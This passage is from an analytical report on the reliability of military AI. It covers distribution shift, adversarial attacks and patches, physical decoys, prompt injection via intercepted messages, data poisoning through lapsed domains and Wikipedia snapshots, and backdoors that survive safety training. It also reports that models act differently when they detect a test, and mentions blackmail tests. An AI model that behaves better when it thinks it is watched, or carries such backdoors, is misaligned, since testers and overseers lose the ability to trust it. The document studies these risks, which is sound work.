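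Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a newer benchmark, *ATRNet-STAR*, that was meant to be more realistic. They took radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of surroundings, from bare soil to city streets. They tested ten recognition methods, first with a random split of the images and then with one condition changed at a time. The table gives the best result any method achieved; guessing would score 2.5%.

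| What differed between training and test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Polarisation of the radar waves | 84.6% |
| Steepness of view (trained at 15°, tested at 30° to 60°) | 43.1% |
| Surroundings (trained in plain scenes, tested in cluttered ones) | 33.6% |
| Side from which the radar saw the vehicle | 29.0% |

So the term "distribution shift" is too broad to be much use for prediction by itself. A change of frequency band lowered scores by about seven points, and a change of surroundings lowered them by more than sixty. A shortage of training images doesn't explain the difference, because the polarisation and steepness tests used similar numbers. The ranking of the methods also changed. SARATR-X, the network with the best score on the random split, got 19.5% in new surroundings.

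The random-split score may be inflated. Shaya notes that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, and a random split can put one in the training set and another in the test set.

He also repeated the change of surroundings with his own network, whose accuracy fell from 96.8% in familiar scenes to 22.8% in new ones. When he hid the background in both training and test, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of the loss, but most of it remained. Liu and colleagues suggest that the rest arises because buildings and trees block part of a vehicle's echo or add their own to it, which alters the image of the vehicle.

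In another experiment Shaya kept the number of training images fixed and varied only their angle. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. He then imitated a reference library with gaps. He trained the network on thirty types of vehicle at two angles and ten other types at only one of those angles, then tested it at the other angle. With the two angles 45 degrees apart, it correctly identified 9% of images of the ten types. It would have done better, at 22.4%, if the library had contained no vehicles at the test angle. It labelled nearly 90% of the images of the ten types as one of the other thirty, apparently because it had learned to associate that angle only with those thirty.

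Shaya calls these identifications confident, but the experiment counted the errors without measuring the system's confidence in them. All the vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are civilian, and Liu and colleagues kept them at set distances from each other to study each vehicle's own radar image. But an army's library will also have gaps. If it has many examples of military vehicles and few of farm machines, a similar effect could cause the system to misidentify an unfamiliar harvester as a launcher.

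### Language models in unfamiliar situations

Unlike the radar networks, which choose from a list of labels, the commercial models now in military use write text and handle a wide range of tasks, but their reliability still depends on what people ask. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which leading models made up facts when answering 27% to 85% of short factual questions, and up to 94% of questions about things that do not exist. An analyst could ask such a question after reading a garbled report that mentions a nonexistent enemy brigade.

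A more ambitious argument appears in CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a March working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It concerns misalignment, meaning that a system pursues something other than what its makers intended. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training cannot distinguish the intended goal from another goal that produces the same behaviour in training. In a well-known experiment, an agent learned to run through obstacle courses towards a coin that always lay at the right-hand end.
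2. The difference shows when conditions change. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right as before.
3. War is full of friction, deception and sudden change, so it is especially likely to produce conditions that training did not cover, and hidden misalignment may surface there.
4. Tests may not reveal the problem beforehand, because some models behave better when they recognise that they are being tested.

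The evidence for the last step comes mainly from Anthropic. In some of the company's misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with under 10% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with this awareness, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often.

The premises about hidden goals seem sound, and Shaya's networks are a close parallel. Their makers wanted them to recognise vehicles, but they partly learned to recognise fields. This happened without an adversary or any deception by the networks. The premise about war is weaker because CNAS presents it as a possibility and has no wartime data. Language models have also been trained on an enormous amount of writing about war, and they may not handle a situation badly just because its details are new to them.

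Test awareness makes assurance harder, because it adds a difference between test and use that testers can't remove by copying the battlefield more faithfully. If a model detects that it is being tested, it may fail less often than it would in use, however realistic the photographs and reports are. Grading a sample of real traffic would avoid this, but only after deployment. The published percentages come from 2025 models that Anthropic has since replaced several times over, so 80% is not a current rate. They also come from tests of whether a model would do something like blackmail an executive, and a request to summarise radio intercepts may look much less like a test. CNAS itself observes that misbehaviour has so far been worse in experiments than in deployed systems. It is also unclear whether a war would make a model more or less likely to treat a request as a test, since a real request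 to rank missile sites might look staged.

### Would broader data or local retraining remove the problem?

Engineers who build these systems might object that the models described above had too little of the right data. On this view, training a model on snow as well as sand, and updating it when it reaches a new place, should close the gap. Good evidence supports this view, some of it from Maven itself.

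The Maven team first deployed its software in December 2017, to analyze video from a small ScanEagle drone in the Middle East. The team had trained the software on thousands of hours of drone footage from the same part of the world, but the new location had more scrub, fewer buildings and some unexpected animals. A few days in, the software identified people, cars and buildings correctly about 60% of the time. After six updates in about eight days, it reached about 80%, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, considered the first five days of a deployment essential for this kind of tuning.

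The numbers come from the people running the programme, and the article doesn't explain how they measured them. Maven's 60% score in 2024 came from different tasks, so it isn't evidence that the gain was lost. The episode shows that retraining can help quickly when analysts are on hand to correct mistakes and the drone keeps watching the same place.

In a more careful measurement, Fang and colleagues, some of whom work at the Army Research Laboratory, took car detectors trained on images from New Zealand or from the DOTA dataset and applied them to images from Utah. The detectors scored between 50 and 71 out of 100 on AP50, which rewards finding more of the cars with fewer false alarms. The researchers then collected Utah images labelled only for whether each contained a car, and used an image generator to turn these into fully labelled artificial ones. Retraining on those raised the scores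 to between 67 and 76. The paper does not include a detector trained on real Utah images with full labels, so it is unclear how much of the original loss the retraining recovered.

Labels made the difference. Fang and colleagues also tried five methods that adapt a detector using unlabelled local images, each from both starting collections. In nine of the ten comparisons, the adapted detector did worse in Utah than the same kind of detector without adaptation. Broader training data didn't help much either. Three general-purpose detectors, built to find any object a user names, scored between 9 and 18. Those detectors are a few years old, and newer ones may be better, but the result with radar was similar. SARATR-X had trained on about 180,000 radar images before Shaya tested it, yet it relied on the background even more than a network that had started from ordinary photographs.

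The right data can also be very hard to get. ATRNet-STAR took almost two years to make, even though its makers could hire the vehicles and park them where they liked. Developers can't do that with an enemy's missile launchers, and if the enemy hides them under nets and puts out decoys, even the available pictures are unrepresentative. Ordinary bad weather is also poorly covered. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) finds that datasets for training systems to spot drones often lack different seasons and bad weather. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, found a public set of military drone images too narrow and made thermal and night-vision sets to supplement it. Artificial images can fill some of the gaps, especially alongside a few real ones, but Mokayed and colleagues wrote that detectors trained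 on artificial snow did not work well in real snow.

Testing has to grow along with training. If a buyer cares about ten kinds of terrain, four seasons, four viewing angles and three sensors, there are 480 combinations to test. Showing a failure rate below 1% in each would take about 300 trials without a failure, or 144,000 labelled cases in total for every kind of target. Some results carry over between neighbouring conditions, which would reduce the number. In Shaya's experiments, a network trained at 30 degrees scored 88% at that angle and still scored 71% at 45 degrees.

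Someone also has to notice that retraining is needed. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) studies software that detects shift during use, and evaluates it on speed as well as accuracy because a drone may have to run it on board with little computing power. Shaya proposes a simpler check for radar. The operator always knows the angle of the image, so the system can compare it with the angles in its library and pass the case to an analyst when the gap is too large. This is a good rule because it doesn't depend on the network's confidence in its own output. It would have caught the change of angle in the Air Force's missile test, provided someone had recorded the training angles, but it wouldn't catch a change of surroundings, which is harder to express as a number.

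The objection therefore holds where people can foresee a condition, collect labelled examples of it and test on them before anyone relies on the result. It is much weaker for the delivery truck, because a thousand new photographs of trucks in the area will not show which ones carry ammunition if they all look the same from above. To tell them apart, the army needs information from a source other than the photographs, and it has to keep that information up to date.

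## Inputs chosen by the opponent

An army may move ammunition in delivery trucks simply because it has no other trucks left. If it does so because it has noticed that the other side never strikes them, it is choosing the inputs to the other side's software. This violates the second half of the benign-data assumption, which is that nobody picks inputs to make the system fail. Changing a trained model's input so that it gives a wrong output is called an evasion attack. The attacker alters the scene, signal or file that reaches the model, but not the model itself.

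### What the attacker knows and can touch

An attacker with full access has a copy of the model and can calculate how each pixel affects its answer. An attacker with query-only access can send inputs and read the answers, as any customer of a commercial model can. An attacker with no access has to build a substitute model, develop an attack on it, and hope the attack also fools the real one. A digital attack edits the image file, while a physical attack changes what is in front of the sensor, for instance with paint.

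An attack developed on a substitute model often works on the real target. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND Corporation study, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues trained a small network to sort pictures into ten classes, then attacked it with different amounts of inside knowledge.

| What the attacker had | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73% |
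| A complete copy of the network | 8% |
| Its training data and its design | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Keeping the network completely secret raised its accuracy under attack by only ten percentage points. Attackers without access may have had an advantage, because their substitute network learned from the same public collection of pictures as the target. But when the researchers blurred the substitute's training pictures to imitate a different camera, the target's accuracy under attack rose only from 18% to 20%.

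In all these cases the attacker could edit every pixel. An opponent who can do that to a military system has already broken into its network, and could probably do worse damage there. The National Academies report for the Air Force likewise warns that ordinary attacks on software and networks may be a larger risk than the new attacks on AI. It adds that an opponent can cause errors without a break-in by altering the scene.

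### How small changes add up

Write an image as a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, with correct label $y$. The attacker adds a list of changes $\delta$, none of them larger than a small limit $\epsilon$, and looks for the changes that do the most damage:

$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} \; \ell(x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here the loss $\ell$ is a graded score instead of a 0 or 1. It rises as the model's output moves away from the correct answer, so the attacker can tell whether a change to the input is helping.

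The best-known account of why tiny changes can do so much comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Consider a very simple model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every input by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the score, and the weights have average size $m$, the score moves by

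$$\epsilon \times m \times n$$

If an opponent changes each of 10,000 inputs by 0.01 and the weights average 0.1, the score can move by 10 because all the changes shift it in the same direction, even though no single change is noticeable.

Random noise of the same size moves the score far less, because its effects mostly cancel. If every weight had size 0.1 and the direction of each change were chosen by coin toss, the score would typically move by about 0.1, a hundred times less than under attack. A model can therefore pass every test on grainy photographs and still be very easy to attack.

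To attack a deep network, an attacker can calculate how changing each pixel affects the network's loss, using ordinary training software. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a type of network that misread about 1% of handwritten digits. When they changed each pixel by up to a quarter of its full range, the network misread 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%, although people could still read them. As in the Air Force's missile test, a rule that sent low-confidence cases to a person would have caught few of these errors.

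The arithmetic is exact for the simple model, but whether it explains the failures of deep networks is less certain. Most deep networks are made up of many linear pieces, and the explanation assumes that the network is nearly linear around any one image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that the path from an image to its attacked version crosses many pieces, more than a path in a random direction does. The attack works, but the usual explanation for it is therefore at best incomplete.

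### Training against attacks, and what it costs

The main defence is adversarial training. For each training example, the developer first solves the attacker's problem and then trains the model on the altered version. With $\theta$ standing for the model's adjustable numbers, the aim is

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_x P(x) \max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} \ell_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)$$

Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst losses an attacker could cause on each input, rather than the average loss, as ordinary training does. This applies only if the attacker is limited to small changes to pixels.

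In the 2014 experiments, adversarial training cut the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4%. Many other defences followed, and a good number failed when they were attacked properly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) got past seven of nine defences from papers that a leading conference had just accepted. Several of these defences had only made the gradient hard to calculate, which stopped the standard attacks but left the weakness in place.

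Testing has since become stricter. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, runs the same four attacks on every entry. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared RobustBench's 186 models with ordinary, undefended ones. The table shows the most robust model on each of two standard image collections.

| | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | ImageNet (1,000 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change allowed to each pixel value | 3.1% of its range | 1.6% of its range |
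| Best ordinary model, clean images | 99.5% | 91.0% |
| Most robust model, clean images | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| Most robust model, attacked images | 75.3% | 62.1% |

The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so later models may do better. The loss in ordinary accuracy also depends on which ordinary model is used for comparison. All thirty defended ImageNet models together average 17.9 points below the best ordinary model, but only 8.5 points below an ordinary model of the same design.

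Whether the defended model is worth its lower accuracy on ordinary images depends on how often someone attacks. If the best ordinary ImageNet model gets every attacked image wrong, the defended model makes fewer mistakes overall only when the opponent attacks more than about one image in six. A shop that sorts product photographs will never face attacks at close to that rate, so the ordinary model is the right choice for it. An army might decide differently, since an opponent will attack the images that matter most. If a mistake on an attacked image does ten times as much harm as any other mistake, the threshold falls to about one image in fifty.

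Accuracy measured on attacked images depends on how strong the attack is. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists results for defended ImageNet models under a single strong attack and under RobustBench's set of four attacks. For eleven of those models, the set of four lowered accuracy by a further two to six points. A future attack might lower it more.

Certified robustness is meant to remove this doubt with a proof. In the simple model above, no permitted change can move the score by more than 10. If an image scores 15 and the answer changes at zero, the answer is safe from every permitted attack, including unknown ones. For deep networks, the exact limit is usually too hard to calculate, so certification methods use a cautious one. They therefore fail to certify some images that are safe, and the certified share can never be higher than the share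 that survives a real attack of the same size. Developers also usually have to train a model specially to make the proofs work, which lowers its accuracy on unaltered images.

Both defences apply only to the kinds of change the developer specified. A tyre on an aircraft's wing completely changes a small part of the picture, so a certificate for changes of 1.6% per pixel does not cover it. Researchers can also specify patches of a given size, but nobody has a formula that covers everything a person might put on an aircraft.

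### Patches on a Jeep

An opponent can't normally edit a camera's output, so researchers have tried attacks that can be printed and placed in the camera's view. An adversarial patch is a pattern, often colourful, designed to cause errors in a model's output when the patch appears in the picture.

Zhang and colleagues tested printed patches in the high desert. They attached some to a Jeep, laid others along its route, and filmed it from a drone at heights up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They had full knowledge of the three detectors they were trying to fool. When they added the patches digitally to test images, detection fell to nearly zero. In the field, the patches confused the detectors at about 100 feet, for example by causing one to detect the Jeep as two objects. At greater heights, the camera could not resolve the pattern and the effect disappeared.

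The study concludes that a patch meant to work from realistic distances might have to be as large as a football field, which rules it out for anything that moves. It also calculates that even if a patch worked on 99% of video frames, a detector running at 30 frames a second would still spot the vehicle about every 3.3 seconds.

That calculation treats the frames as independent, but neighbouring frames are nearly the same, so a patch that works in one will usually work in the next. The vehicle could therefore go undetected for much longer than 3.3 seconds and then be detected for a while, perhaps when the drone turns. The trial is also weak evidence about detectors in general, because two of the three had not been designed for desert scenes, and one often misclassified the Jeep as a building even without a patch. Still, the basic finding is believable, because a pattern has no effect if the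 camera can't resolve it.

The same study simulated metal reflectors on vehicles in radar images. The reflectors cut a detector's score from 57 to 32 out of 100, but retraining the detector on images with reflectors raised the score to 56. The reflectors also show up as bright spots, which could draw attention to the vehicles they are meant to hide.

Zhang and colleagues expect a combination of sensors to make such attacks much harder, since a printed pattern that fools a camera has no effect on a radar. That seems right, but they also describe how a combination can fail without any attack. In March 2018 an Uber test car with cameras, radar and laser sensors killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In the last 5.6 seconds its software reclassified her at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of her movements. The same object can be hard for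 several sensors to identify, so a simple majority vote between them may not be enough.

### Somersaults, tyres and wooden launchers

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, built a detector to warn a squad when people approached. Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, the engineers asked them to reach the sensor without being detected. All eight succeeded, Phil Root of DARPA told the writer Paul Scharre, whose account appears in Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023). Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling, and another held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

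This was a one-day trial of a prototype trained mostly on people walking, and Scharre cautioned that it didn't show what detectors could do in 2023. Even if the eight attempts had been independent, eight evasions would be consistent with a detection rate of up to about 31%, and the attempts by the two men under one box clearly weren't independent. Still, the Marines needed no copy of the model and no queries to evade it. A human guard would probably have noticed the box, but the Marines only had to guess that the software had learned what a walking person looks like.

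In the best-known wartime example, Russia laid tyres over the wings and bodies of Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at the Engels-2 air base, which Ukrainian drones had attacked several times. The tyres appear in satellite pictures from 2023 onwards. According to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024), Russia also painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac. At about the same time, Ukraine was acquiring missiles that match images from their seekers against stored images of a target.

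The headline's further claim that the US military has confirmed the purpose of the tyres goes a little too far. The claim relies on remarks by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, at an event transcribed in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024). In the quoted passage, Moore said that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. She called this a "classic unclassified example" and did not mention Russia or its reasons. Her remark is good evidence that the trick can work on some models, but weaker evidence of what Russia intended.

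It is not known how well the tyres have protected the aircraft. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled small drones into Russia by truck and attacked several air bases. *Ukrainian drone attack on Russian air bases is lesson for West* (Burrows, 2025), an Associated Press report, describes video of the drones flying over aircraft, some with tyres on them. Satellite pictures showed seven destroyed bombers at one base, but the report does not specify whether any of them had tyres. Human pilots also guided the drones for part of the flight, and a person can recognise a bomber under tyres. The Council on Foreign Relations cites reports that Ukraine had trained some of its targeting software on aircraft in museums, which presumably had no tyres on their wings. If so, the tyres might have mattered when the software was in control, but nobody has published a comparison of aircraft with and without tyres.

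Decoys make a system detect something that isn't there. Ukraine has built wooden copies of the American HIMARS rocket launcher to draw Russian missiles, as Burrows reports. Russia has sent unarmed drones along with armed ones. ABC News' *Operation False Target*, another Associated Press investigation, cites sources who said these decoys made up more than half of the drones aimed at Ukraine, and they looked the same as the armed ones on radar.

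Good decoys limit how accurate any detector can be. If an army sets out four convincing wooden launchers for every real one, a model that finds every launcher-shaped object will be right at most a fifth of the time. As with the delivery trucks, more photographs won't help, but heat or radio signals might.

Not all of these examples are evidence of a weakness in AI. The reports on the launchers and drones do not show that machine learning picked the targets, and decoys fooled people long before software existed. The tyres and cardboard boxes are more worrying because they might fool a model but not a person.

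### Do real attackers need the mathematics?

Several researchers argue that the danger from calculated attacks is exaggerated. Put together, their case runs roughly as follows:

1. A calculated attack needs knowledge of the model, or at least a good substitute for it, which real attackers seldom have.
2. Physical delivery is unreliable, because the attacker can't control the distance, the angle or the light.
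3. Simpler methods usually do the same job for less.
4. Defenders should therefore spend their money on the simple methods and on ordinary security, and much less on attacks from the laboratory.

The evidence on the simpler methods is fairly good. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argued that real attackers use simple tactics against machine learning rather than attacks calculated from gradients, the slopes that show how a model's output changes with its input. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) recounts that paper's study of 100 web pages that had apparently evaded a classifier for fraudulent sites. The fraudsters had cropped images, masked parts of them or stretched logos. Microsoft's own testers also found that crude methods fool many vision models.

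*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detection software, where there is still no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published "real-world" cases and sorted them by what limited the risk. In some, the attacker had no reason to bother. In others, security measures outside machine learning would have largely dealt with the problem, and some were carried out by academics who meant no harm.

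Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for the military, judging that calculated attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies. In one test, they tried to stop software from recognising speakers of Mandarin. The software identified 82% of recordings correctly without interference, 70% under a well-known calculated attack, 56% with added static and 32% when the recording quality was lowered. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the calculated attack had been designed to fool transcription software, not speaker recognition. It was also much harder to detect afterwards than the crude methods, though that may not matter to an opponent who only wants to stay unidentified for an afternoon.

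Cheap deception makes the objection irrelevant to whether an army can treat its data as benign. That assumption fails as soon as an opponent arranges the scene, whatever the method. The objection's third premise, that the opponent has cheap methods that work, even supports this point. The RAND study can't settle the matter either way, because it deliberately left decoys and other false alarms for later research.

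The objection is still largely right about what to do. If an army spends its budget on adversarial training against tiny pixel changes, its detector can still be fooled by a cardboard box. The army would do better to have Marines try to beat the detector for a week before anyone relies on it. DARPA's test was good in this sense because it found the weakness in a single day.

Calculated attacks may still be a threat in war. The evidence for dismissing them comes largely from commercial attackers such as fraudsters, who need a quick profit, while a state can spend years on one problem. A company may eventually find a fraudulent page that its filter missed, but an army may never learn about a launcher that it didn't see, so a lack of recorded cases is weaker evidence that such attacks are rare in war.

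Patch size may not be a decisive obstacle either. Zhang and colleagues called the necessary patches absurdly large, but accepted that they might be feasible for stationary targets. Russia has since painted full outlines of bombers on its tarmac, and a Tu-95 is about 50 metres across. These outlines aren't calculated patterns, but they show that an air force will paint on a large scale if it expects some benefit. The study also reported newer attacks on speaker recognition that needed only queries and worked through loudspeakers in a quiet room, and warned that such methods could be approaching practical use.

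Cheap deception may also become more expensive. General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, said in 2024 that an inflatable fighter would no longer convince anyone, according to The War Zone. A good decoy now has to imitate an aircraft's signals and daily routine. If so, better detection helps the defender even when it can't defeat deception outright, because it raises the cost of each attempt and so shrinks the opponent's reach, in the sense used earlier.

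### Instructions hidden in text

Language models have a weakness that a vehicle detector doesn't, because they receive both their instructions and the material they work on as text. In a prompt injection, someone puts instructions into that material, and the model follows them as though they came from its user. For example, an army might ask a model to summarise intercepted messages, one of which contains an instruction to leave a certain unit out of the summary.

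A model might obey a sentence addressed to it in an intercepted message, whereas an analyst would find the sentence suspicious. An ordinary lie in the message may fool an analyst as easily as a model. The attacker needs only a good chance that the model will read the message, not a copy of the model or access to the army's network. The attacker can also practise on the commercial version.

Developers train models to give less weight to instructions found in documents, and they add filters that look for suspicious text. Researchers who tested these defences in 2025 and 2026 generally found that those which did well against a fixed list of attacks did much worse against attackers who could study them and adapt, as had happened with the image defences of 2018. Text is harder to defend than images in one way, because it has no natural equivalent of $\epsilon$. A single added word can reverse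 the meaning of a sentence, so limiting the size of the change gives little protection.

The risk depends heavily on who writes the material. A model that checks travel forms filled in by department staff rarely reads anything an opponent has written. The risk is higher if it also reads web pages or outside email, and higher still if it reads intercepts, many of which the opponent wrote. If the model summarizes those intercepts, a person who checks only the summary may not notice that a unit is missing. To find out, they would have to check the messages, and the army bought the model so that they wouldn't have to read them all.

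## Training data the opponent can reach

Data poisoning means altering a model's training data, for example by adding text or pictures, so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. It can affect every answer the model gives for as long as the army uses it, whereas an instruction hidden in an intercepted message affects only the summary that covers that message. If an opponent can poison the training data, the benign-data assumption fails before anyone deploys the system, and possibly before the army has chosen a supplier.

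### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

The crudest form of poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy, for instance by mislabelling many pictures. Ordinary testing is good at catching this if the test labels are sound, because the score falls and the developer can withhold the model. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer to one input, such as a single photograph, and leaves its other answers alone. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase or a painted mark. An attacker can add the trigger to any input later, so a backdoor is more useful in war than a fault tied to one photograph.

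A language model can pick up a backdoor through ordinary training. If a few hundred documents contain a made-up word followed by nonsense, training on them strengthens the link between the two. The word appears nowhere else, so the other documents do little to weaken the link, and the model's behaviour on normal text hardly changes.

If a share $q$ of ordinary inputs contains the trigger, the chance that $n$ random tests all miss it is

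$$(1-q)^n$$

If the trigger appears in one input in a million, the chance that 10,000 tests all miss it is about 99%. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once. If the model also got 1% of ordinary inputs wrong, the few triggered failures would be mixed in with about 30,000 ordinary ones. An attacker can choose a far rarer trigger, such as a string of random letters. In the earlier notation, the backdoor adds at most one in a million to the average loss $L(P)$, but it can raise the worst loss to 1.

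### From web crawl to fine-tuning

Many parties handle a commercial model's data, and the table traces that data from the first web crawl to the finished product. The last row isn't part of training, but people discussing propaganda often confuse the two.

| Step | What goes in | Who outside the developer can alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | Billions of pages | Anyone who can publish a page or edit Wikipedia |
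| Ready-made datasets | Collected text, or lists of links to pictures | The people who maintain them, and anyone who buys a lapsed web address on the list |
| Fine-tuning | Model answers, and grades for answers | Contractors who write and grade them, and users whose feedback the developer reuses |
| Adaptation for one customer | The customer's documents or labelled images | Labelling firms, integrators and whoever controls the scenes in the images |
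| Looking things up during use | Web pages or files found by a search | Whoever wrote them |

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how easily a stranger could get material into the first two steps. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. When an owner lets an address lapse, someone else can buy it and put a different picture under the old caption. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the pictures in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets.

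They then replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on that copy. In 60% of attempts, the model gave a targeted picture the wrong label they had chosen. They also bought some of the lapsed addresses, served nothing harmful from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned.

Wikipedia had a different weakness. It publishes a copy of the whole encyclopedia twice a month, copying the articles in a predictable order. An attacker who changes an article just before it is copied gets the change into the copy, even if an editor soon removes it from the live site. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter the copies of 6.5% of English articles this way, and a median of 8.2% across the other languages they examined. They added that bans and limits on editing would keep a real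 attacker well below those figures.

These measurements date from 2022 and 2023, and several of the datasets have since added protections. A large laboratory that runs its own crawl is also less exposed to lapsed links. But its crawler still collects pages written by strangers, so the number of malicious pages an attacker needs matters a great deal.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Large models would then be harder to poison, because they train on more text. A team mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

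Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and used proportionally more text for larger models. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of normal text, a trigger and several hundred random tokens. They then gave the models 300 passages with and without the trigger, and measured how much less predictable the continuations became when the trigger was present.

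One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but with 250, models of every size tested produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of that text, the attack would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The result held in smaller experiments. In one, a trigger switched a model from English to German. The model generally ignored strings that merely resembled the trigger, so a tester who tried a similar string would probably have noticed nothing. In another, the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples they needed.

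This is strong evidence that a larger training set doesn't protect a model by diluting the poison, at least for simple behaviours. It is much weaker evidence that someone could poison a current commercial model in a militarily useful way. The researchers put the documents straight into the training set, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have got past a laboratory's filters, which look for this sort of junk text. Producing gibberish is also easy to teach and easy to notice, whereas leaving one army's vehicles out of a summary is harder to notice and might take more examples to teach. The largest model was small by current standards. Training on further clean text slowly weakened the English-to-German backdoor, and the researchers did not test whether backdoors planted this way survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a product.

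### Surviving safety training

There is better evidence that an existing backdoor can survive fine-tuning. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared. One model wrote safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the hidden behaviour could survive standard safety training, including adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safer in tests but kept the backdoor.

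But Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors deliberately, with full control of the later training, rather than through poisoned web pages. They showed that a planted backdoor could last, and Souly and colleagues showed that a few documents could plant one, but neither study carried out the whole attack from web page to finished product. Souly and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that came closer, in which a gibberish backdoor planted in early training survived two kinds of fine-tuning. That experiment used models of up to 7 billion parameters and assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data.

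Detection has improved since then. According to the review in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, have separated imminent misbehaviour from normal behaviour almost perfectly in models with planted backdoors, without being told the trigger. The review also describes a specialised form of adversarial training that has removed some backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) found that different backdoors share some internal features. Their detector recognised kinds of backdoor it had not seen before, in three families of models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and suppressing the shared features made the attacks succeed less often.

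Finding the trigger itself is harder. A Microsoft scanner lets a model generate text without a prompt and searches the output for memorised pieces of the poisoned documents. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this kind of sampling on a backdoor involving Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have set it off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that the internal features that respond to a trigger are not always those that control the behaviour, so switching off the features that respond may leave the behaviour intact.

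Rare triggers also make a good detector less useful in daily operation, for the same reason that rare launchers do. If a probe catches 99% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags one normal input in a thousand, and one input in a million carries the trigger, it will raise about a thousand false alarms for each real one. To limit false alarms, an army could run the probe only on its most important requests. But most of these methods need access to the model's internals, so a customer without a copy of the model has to ask the supplier to run them.

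### Propaganda where models will read it

A state can also influence models without any trigger, by publishing large amounts of text that favours its side. The best-known example is Pravda, a group of pro-Russian websites that published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), who work for the news-rating company NewsGuard, reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The audit covered 15 false stories and did not publish results for individual chatbots, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*. NewsGuard (2025) had a commercial interest in the finding, because four days after the audit it launched a paid service to protect AI companies from such propaganda.

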